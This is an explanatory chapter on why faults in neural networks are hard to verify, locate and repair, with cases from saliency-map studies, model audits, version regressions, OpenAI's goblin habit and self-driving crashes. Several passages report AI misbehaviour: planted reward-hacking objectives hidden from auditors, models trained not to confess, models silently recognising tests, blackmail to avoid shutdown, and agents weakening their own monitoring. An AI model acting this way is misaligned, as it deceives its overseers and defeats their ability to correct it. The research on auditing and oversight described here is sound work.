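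In a larger network, every unit that might be zero or positive can double the number of cases. Verification programs avoid many of these cases, for example by showing that a unit stays at zero over the whole range. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, could check networks with 300 units from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

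Those networks were small, and their inputs were quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. An engineer can write requirements for these quantities as ranges of numbers. The inputs to a pedestrian detector are pixels, and nobody has specified which combinations of pixels show a person. Researchers therefore often prove something easier, that small changes to one image do not alter the model's label for it.

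Such a proof can cover far more images than anyone could test. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, changes of up to two shades per pixel produce as many as 10^548 versions. But there are about 10^1888 possible pictures of that size, so the proof covers about one in 10^1340 of them. A pedestrian who takes one step, or a cloud that darkens the whole street, can change many pixels by much more than two shades.

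A model's decision can also be proven stable and still be wrong. The braking network fails to brake for a pedestrian when both inputs are 0.9. If each input varies by up to 0.02 in either direction, the score never rises above 0.148, which proves that changes this small do not make the network brake.

The proof that the car always brakes in the range above starts from x1 and x2, the numbers that the camera system supplies. It does not establish that x1 will be at least 0.8 whenever a person is standing in the road, or that the brakes can stop the car in time. To prove that the car avoids people, a manufacturer would need a mathematical description of how people can appear to the camera, of the road, and of how the car and the people move.

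## Can looking inside the model find bugs that tests miss?

After next_date has returned 29 February 1900, a programmer can read its code to find the faulty line. A careful reader may also notice that the century rule is missing before anyone has tried that date. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, aims to let engineers do both with a neural network. A method that explains known failures may not find unsuspected faults, because someone investigating a known failure already knows roughly what to look for.

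### Heat maps

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a popular way to explain an image model's output by colouring the parts of the image that mattered most. The simplest version calculates a slope for each pixel, which is the rate at which the model's score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and colours the pixel by the size of the slope. In the braking network, the score for the image that failed is 1.5·x1 − 1.4·x2, so the slopes are 1.5 for the upright shape and −1.4 for the dark background. A heat map that ignores the minus sign would colour both about equally, so an engineer would learn that the background mattered, but not that darkness counted against braking.

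Other methods change the calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative slopes to zero as it works back through the layers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a useful map should change. The maps of plain slopes did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in any picture without using a model, so a developer who used them for debugging would have learned mostly about the photograph, not the model.

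*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that this result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test.

Passing such a test does not show that a map helps anyone find a bug. To check that, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. In one experiment, they pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. All the heat-map methods they tried gave weight to the background, so the maps revealed this bug. In another experiment, they swapped 10% of the labels. The map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a model trained with the right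 label, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw images, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected models with wrong labels or damaged weights, but mainly because the answers were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds, giving it a median rating of 2 or 3 depending on the type of map, and some testers recommended it.

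*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when users, unlike the researchers in that study, don't know where to look. The team trained models to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one age group. Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were in the image, but were unreliable for the blur. When the tag was absent from the X-rays, the heat maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

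A further trial used dog pictures and 200 participants, half of whom received no warning about possible flaws. The unwarned participants gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made people a little warier, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among people who had received a warning and used a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names.

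*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It tests this by comparing explanations from models that use a shortcut with explanations from models that don't, but a developer with one finished model usually has no shortcut-free version for comparison. Explanations have helped researchers notice a real shortcut, the litigation codes on tobacco documents, but those codes were printed on the page, where a person could recognise them as irrelevant.

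### From units to features

More recent methods work with activations, the values that a model's units take during a run. One fact may be spread over many units, so the activations are hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the facts again. Engineers build and use one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of data and save the activations at one layer. Each activation is a long list of numbers.
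2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list as a sum of fixed patterns, called features, each multiplied by a strength. There are usually many more features than units.
3. They penalise the autoencoder for using many features at once, so that it describes each activation with only a few.
4. They, or a language model, look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a name.

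In its basic form, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total strength of the features)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The two mixed units from earlier are u1 = x1 + x2 and u2 = x1 − x2. An upright shape on a light background gives the activation (0.9, 0.9), and a dark background without a shape gives (0.9, −0.9). The autoencoder can rebuild each activation with a single feature, the first as 0.9 × (1, 1) and the second as 0.9 × (1, −1). If it had one feature per unit instead, it would need both features for each activation. The penalty is therefore lower for the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which correspond exactly to x1 and x2, although nobody gave the autoencoder the formulas.

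The method can also merge facts. If nearly all the training images showed upright shapes at night, the activation would usually be about (1.8, 0), and the autoencoder might learn (1, 0) as a single feature for both "upright" and "night". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that features can also have unpredictable gaps in what they cover and are sometimes hard to name.

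Circuit tracing links features into a graph. For one input, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, then delete the weakest links so that a person can follow the rest from input to output. If the features in the braking network are "upright shape" and "dark background", the graph for the failed image would have two paths to the score. The upright shape would add 1.35 and the dark background would subtract 1.26, leaving 0.09.

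Anthropic researchers applied this method to the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before writing the second, the model already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". Such a graph describes only one input, and it leaves out the deleted links and any part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild. The 2025 method also didn't explain why the model drew on particular earlier words at each step.

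Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, so the description has to carry information about the original. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions are easy to read but can be false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model was processing. The researchers look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them by other methods.

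### Explaining a failure that engineers have seen

Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, although the prompt was entirely in English. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. An ordinary record of the model's arithmetic would not have let them trace the failure to this bug in the data.

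They may not have needed the tool. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took this case and three others from the same research and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. They asked each model ten times per case for the five most likely explanations. One model put the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and the other did so in three. Across all four cases, the cause the tool found was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

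An engineer with a list of guesses still has to decide which one is right, and an internal tool might help. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the wrong upper limit, such as 9. The code called the two parameters "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error, which showed that the names had misled the model. Renaming the parameters is the kind of experiment Zeller recommends, and it needs no access to the model's weights.

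The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma 3, half of them true. Each claim was that a certain edit to the prompt would change a certain behaviour. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged each claim with or without a tool for looking inside Gemma 3. The tools were sparse autoencoders, written descriptions of activations, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of them improved the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004. The written descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

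Engineers have little need for internal tools to investigate these behaviours, because they can do so by editing the prompt. Developers mostly want such tools for questions that no simple experiment can settle. Anthropic, for example, used them to examine whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 had recognised a test without saying so, as described in the models' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). Because the right answer in those cases is unknown, nobody can measure how often the tools find it. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign, though not a decisive one, for how well the tools work on these harder questions.

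### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers measure how well auditors find unsuspected faults by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to people who don't know what the fault is. In the best-known experiment, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, one team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal that it was doing so. Three of four other teams discovered the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

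Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder version of the task. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor had to find the one motive behind dozens of odd habits in a model, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with written descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other internal tools.

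For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many different openings for the target model to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these methods uses the target model's weights or activations.

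The internal tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool changed a model's activations to make it more honest. The overall success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%, because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed up on these false confessions.

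Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One group of models was biased against regulating AI. The auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which produced features related to criticism of government. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder produced a relevant feature, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. So even after reading the activations correctly, the auditor still has to ask the right question to find the fault.

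Other audits suggest that the value of internal access depends on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined medical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. *Pando* (2026) compared models that explain their decisions truthfully with models that give false explanations or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features that the decision depended on.

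An audit of clinical models is closer to ordinary product testing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They then made 24 faulty copies, some of which, for example, underestimated the risk for one group of patients or reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could submit made-up patients and see the predictions but not the weights. In the 72 runs on faulty copies, it found the planted flaw 69 times and almost always listed it first.

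The auditor also produced many weak reports. Of the 1,089 that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in it. The auditor listed more problems per run for sound models (17.3 on average) than for faulty ones (10.0). A doctor or regulator would have to sort through all these reports.

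For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang also let the auditor use the weights. This hardly improved its descriptions of what the networks calculate, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% without. A short audit program found all 24 flaws, more than GPT-6 Astra did, but the researchers wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, so its score doesn't show how well it would find a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of.

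Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially with internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues explain that training a language model on one narrow habit often leaves unusual content in its activations, which stands out because it has no connection to the prompt. A fault that arises in ordinary training may instead come from a normal feature of the prompt, such as a parameter called "max". Success at finding planted flaws could therefore overstate how well the same tools would find flaws in a product.

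### Does a model's written reasoning give its reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can read it without special tools. To check whether the reasoning includes what caused the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes, the cue affected it, and reasoning that doesn't mention the cue has left out a cause.

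Such omissions also occur without planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues ran their experiments on models that reason in writing and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the reasoning, and some in which the reasoning was unfaithful. They also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The predictions improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those answers equally well. The models seem to have learned from the examples, and showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

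Anthropic used its written descriptions of activations to find another gap. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test in 16% of cases, although this never appeared in its written reasoning. The figure was 26% on a common programming benchmark and below 1% in conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot check these figures directly, but the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and this may not be visible in its written reasoning.

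Engineers can also ask one model to explain the decisions of another. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) looked for an exact way to check whether such explanations are correct. They used seven small decision problems, including a walk across a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. A model checker, a program that works through every possible situation, calculated the true chance of success after each move. The researchers asked three language models questions such as which move was best, which was worst, and whether a position was a dead end.

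The best model answered correctly in 85% of cases and the next best in 70%, compared with 51% for random answers. The smallest scored 43% on cases the researchers picked for being hard, but did about as well as chance on cases chosen at random. An explainer that gets facts about the lake wrong cannot reliably explain why a move was good or bad, but getting them all right doesn't ensure that it gives the right reason for a decision, because the test doesn't cover the calculation that produced the move.

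### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can understand directly. An explanation produced afterwards may misdescribe how a black box works, whereas the calculation in a readable model is itself the explanation.

Liu and Yang's stroke models show that readable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. The readable ones were a logistic regression, which mostly adds up a contribution for each fact about the patient, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves that a person can plot and inspect. The rest were neural networks and large collections of decision trees. The researchers measured accuracy with the C statistic, which for deaths is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.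 Both readable types scored 0.794, the tree collections 0.792 and the neural network 0.789.

The one planted flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was in a logistic regression. The flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, so that the disorder lowered the predicted risk of death. The auditor saw only predictions, and the effect was small. In a logistic regression of this kind, the effect is a single number, and a doctor who could read it would see that it had the wrong sign, however small it was.

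The usual objection to readable models is that they do worse on tasks such as recognising images or writing text. The stroke models had 25 inputs that doctors had already defined and recorded, such as age and blood pressure, whereas a camera supplies pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. Models also get harder to read as they grow, even when every term has a name. GPT-6 Astra's own descriptions of the stroke models had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang say a clinician could not take in such a description at a glance.

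A manufacturer could still make part of a product readable. For example, the final braking decision could be a short rule about upright shapes and dark backgrounds. But an opaque network would have to use the pixels to detect whether an upright shape was in the road.

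## Why is a fault hard to repair once it is found?

A programmer who finds the faulty line in next_date can repair it in a minute. The correct repair affects only leap years, and a colleague can confirm this by reading the code. When engineers establish that a car's model misses pedestrians against dark backgrounds, they have no such line to correct. They can change the model's weights, which affects its behavior well beyond the fault, or they can leave the weights alone and change the system around the model.

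| Repair | What it changes | What it may break | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a line of code | One written rule | Other code that relies on the old rule | Reading the change, then rerunning the failed case and the old tests |
| Retraining on new data | Usually all the weights | Anything the model did well before | Testing the whole model again |
| Editing selected weights | A small share of the weights | Other outputs that depend on the same weights | Testing the faulty behaviour and a sample of the rest |
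| Adding an instruction to the prompt | The model's input | The quality of other answers | Running evaluations with and without the instruction |
| Adding an outside filter or correction | What the product does with the output | Correct outputs that resemble faulty ones | Counting missed faults and false alarms |
| Returning to the old version | All the weights, back to an earlier set | Whatever the new version had improved | Checking that the rest of the product still works with it |

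To retrain the car's model, developers would add night-time images of pedestrians. The loss on these images would fall if the model learned to recognise people in the dark, but it would also fall if the model learned to brake for anything upright at night. Training would not favour the first rule over the second unless the developers also thought to add night-time images of objects such as lamp posts.

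In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call the general problem the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers alter the values of one input, retraining may change how the model uses all the others. The same can happen when they add or remove an input, select different data or adjust a training setting.

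The street model that relied partly on pedestrian crossings shows on a small scale how a repair can have side effects. It had a weight of 0.8 for a person and 0.2 for a crossing. If developers add images of people away from crossings, the only weights that fit all the labels are 1 for a person and 0 for a crossing. The weight for crossings changes even though the new images contain no crossings. This side effect is welcome and easy to see, but nobody can list the side effects of a repair in a network with billions of weights.

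Engineers can also change a few weights directly. In the braking network, raising one weight made the car brake for the pedestrian it had missed, but it also made the car brake for a fainter shape. If that shape is a lamp post, the repair causes a needless stop.

An instruction in the prompt is quick to write and easy to withdraw, but it can cause new faults. Anthropic added a word limit to Claude Code's prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The company found that the limit, in combination with other changes to the prompt, made Claude Code worse at programming. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that lists of things not to do can also lower the quality of the latest models' results.

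A filter or correction outside the model can be ordinary code, so engineers can read it. But it may depend on the fault it corrects. Suppose a model underestimates distances by 20% and gives 32 metres for a pedestrian who is 40 metres away. Engineers add a line that multiplies the distance by 1.25, which restores the right figure. Later another team retrains the model, which now correctly gives 40. The old line turns this into 50, and the car brakes too late. Sculley and colleagues warn that when corrections are themselves models, a chain of them can reach a deadlock in which improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

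Returning to the old version is often the fastest remedy, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This is possible only while the old version is still available. Companies that sell access to models retire old versions on a schedule, and their customers have to move to a newer one (Xu and Wu, 2026, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*).

### Fixed cases and broken cases

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 95% to 96%. It may have fixed one case in a hundred and left the rest alone, but the two figures don't show this, because

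new accuracy = old accuracy + share fixed − share newly broken

An update can raise a model's accuracy from 95% to 96% by fixing 3% of cases and breaking 2%. In a million uses, the old model fails 50,000 times and the new one fails 40,000 times. Of those 40,000 failures, 20,000 are cases the old model also failed, and 20,000 are regressions, cases that used to work. From the accuracy figures alone, the number of regressions could be anywhere from 0 to 40,000.

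Such an update can make a product more dangerous even if the product makes fewer mistakes overall. For example, it might eliminate some needless stops but make a car miss pedestrians it used to detect. Drivers who have learned the old version's weaknesses won't be watching for the new failures. And when a carmaker repairs a whole fleet by software update, sometimes as a formal recall, every car gets the new faults.

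Xu and Wu measured regressions in three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 53.0%. GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 17% of those problems and reliably worse on 6%. In the six comparisons where the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

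These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Even in these tests, 54% to 80% of the questions in each comparison showed no practical change, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything" is an exaggeration if taken literally. Repair is still difficult because engineers can't tell in advance which cases will change.

The standard check for regressions is to rerun old cases. One rerun of each is enough for next_date, but not for a language model. When Xu and Wu compared a single answer per question from each version, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were to questions on which the model had reliably got worse. The comparison also missed 115 other such questions.

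Whether a change is a regression also depends on the product. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but the gap almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

Among smaller models, the share of correct answers lost in an update varies widely. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of freely available models. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on a broad multiple-choice test, but it gave wrong answers to 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen2.5 had got only about 42% right. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding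 figure was 2.6%. One problem was to find the weekly income of a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. The old model gave the correct answer, $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, from counting the weekday classes for one day instead of five.

The size of the version number is a poor guide to how many correct answers an update will turn wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with people's. With the instructions unchanged, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong. (The paper describes this as 28.0% of the grades the old model got right. But the old model got 58% right, so that would be only about 16% of all grades, too few to account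 for the 21-point fall in accuracy.) Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the figure was only 2.3%.

Restoring the old model also brings back the failures that the new one fixed. In the example with a million uses, it would remove 20,000 new failures but bring back 30,000 old ones. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the grades, while moving back lost 21.8%.

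A company could try to keep the strengths of both versions by sending only risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence from the new model or a large shift in probabilities between the versions, and found none that worked for every task and update. In three trials they sent the tenth of requests that looked riskiest to the old model. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, and the 1.8-point gain amounts to about three of 164 programming tasks.

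### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete account of how the company traced a fault in its models to their training. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which was mostly harmless.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model's tone was too familiar, and OpenAI started to look for verbal habits in its responses. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

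Mentions of the creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI examined where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. If the model had merely picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

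The prompt explained only part of this, and OpenAI suspected the rewards it used in training. Engineers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

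A third of the goblin mentions came in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. In the training records, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, which can strengthen a habit. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

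OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction left the habit in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction if they want the creature words back.

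The evidence that the reward caused the goblins is strong, but Zeller would ask for one more experiment: training the same model again without the reward to see whether the goblins disappear. OpenAI does not describe doing this. It both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the absence of goblins in a later model would not show which change had worked.

### Would a dangerous fault be as easy to trace?

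The engineers could trace the goblins because a computer can count how often a word appears. They could search millions of responses for the word and compare personalities, versions and training examples, without anyone having to judge whether an answer was right. A missed pedestrian leaves nothing similar to search for in a car's records, because the model outputs "no pedestrian", just as it does for an empty road.

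Rare faults also provide too few cases for statistics of this kind. Suppose a car's model misses one pedestrian in a million, and engineers have collected three failures. Two of them happened in fog, which is present 2.5% of the time. These are the same proportions as for the goblins, but the chance that at least two of three failures fall in a given 2.5% of conditions is

3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³ ≈ 0.0018

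If engineers check 500 conditions that are each as common as fog, they should expect about one to show such a pattern by chance, so the fog may be unrelated to the fault.

Even a dangerous fault, which gets more attention than a funny one and which engineers may be able to reproduce in simulation, can remain unexplained. Tests of the Claude 4 models revealed harmful behaviour in fictional dilemmas, a type of test in which some companies' models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic recalls being unsure at first what was causing the failures, or which repairs would also work outside the situations it had tested. Six months after explaining its goblins, OpenAI was still planning experiments to find out why its agents had weakened its safety monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

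*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the term "outcome-diagnosis gap" for the difference between knowing that something went wrong and knowing why. Liu and Chen examined a stock-trading system that did badly for part of 2026 and then recovered. The account records established the results, but Liu and Chen could not attribute them to a single cause. The model may have met an unfavourable market that later improved, but developers had also changed the code and settings during those months, and nobody had kept a complete record of which version produced each recommendation. In addition, the operator sometimes bought different stocks from the ones the system recommended.

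They distinguish four levels of evidence. For a car that hits a pedestrian at night, these could be:

1. **Outcome:** the car hit a pedestrian.
2. **Comparison:** in similar scenes, this version brakes later than the previous one.
3. **Location:** recordings show that the camera model missed the person and that the brakes worked.
4. **Cause:** retraining with more night-time images removes the failure, while otherwise identical retraining without them does not.

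Good records help with the third level but can't provide the fourth, because they show what happened with one set of weights, not what would have happened with another. A carmaker can investigate this more easily than a trader, who can't rerun the market. Its engineers can run a different version of the model on the recorded camera images and see whether it detects the pedestrian.

An engineer who has found the faulty line in a readable program can usually see what to write instead. An engineer who has traced a failure to a neural network still has to guess at the cause, retrain the network to test the guess, and then check the new network for regressions.

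## What injuries and damage have followed?

Engineers may be unable to say why a network gave a wrong output, but investigators have still explained some accidents in detail, including the two best-known ones involving self-driving cars. They could do this because they asked why the whole product hurt someone, and much of a product is ordinary code and written policy. Self-driving cars also record a great deal of what their sensors and software do.

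### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. A picture in KQED's *Safety Agency* shows the NTSB's playback of the system about a second before impact, with the car's path, the lanes and the distances ahead.

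The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software first labelled her a vehicle and then changed the label several times. It tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, as Bus & Motorcoach News reports.

The changing labels were dangerous because Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A program needs those positions to predict where the object is going. If the sensors place a walker 6 metres to the side of the car's path, and one second later 4.6 metres, the program can calculate that the walker is moving at 1.4 metres per second and will be in front of the car in a little over three seconds. With only the newest position, Uber's software could not calculate a speed, so it relied on what it assumed about objects with the new label,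 for example that a vehicle stays in its lane. The NTSB also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, it needs

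19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

to stop. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was about 108 metres away. With 1.2 seconds left it was 23 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Hard braking from that moment would still have reduced the speed at impact to about 15 miles per hour. However, Uber had programmed the car to hold back for one second while it checked the hazard, to avoid needless stops, and then not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

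Uber relied on the vehicle's operator to handle emergencies, but the operator was looking down towards a phone. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The board's findings do not explain why the model kept changing its label for Herzberg, and perhaps nobody could have explained it. Even without an explanation, a colleague reading Uber's code could have asked what happened to an object's earlier positions when its label changed, since developers know that learned classifiers sometimes relabel the same object. A test with someone pushing a bicycle across an open stretch of road might also have revealed the problem. The model's opacity at most made things worse, because people had written the rules that turned an uncertain label into a late reaction.

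Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Engineers can check this claim by replaying the recorded sensor data, but a replay does not show how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

### The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her about 20 feet (Smart Cities Dive gives these speeds). She survived with serious injuries.

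Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car until the other driver hit her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

The serious errors came afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three of them. The system failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. As a result, the car kept driving instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent also judged that a human driver would have done better.

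Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, since a stopped car blocks traffic and others may run into it, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise's developers had evidently not allowed for the system mistaking this situation for a minor collision. In November 2023, the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

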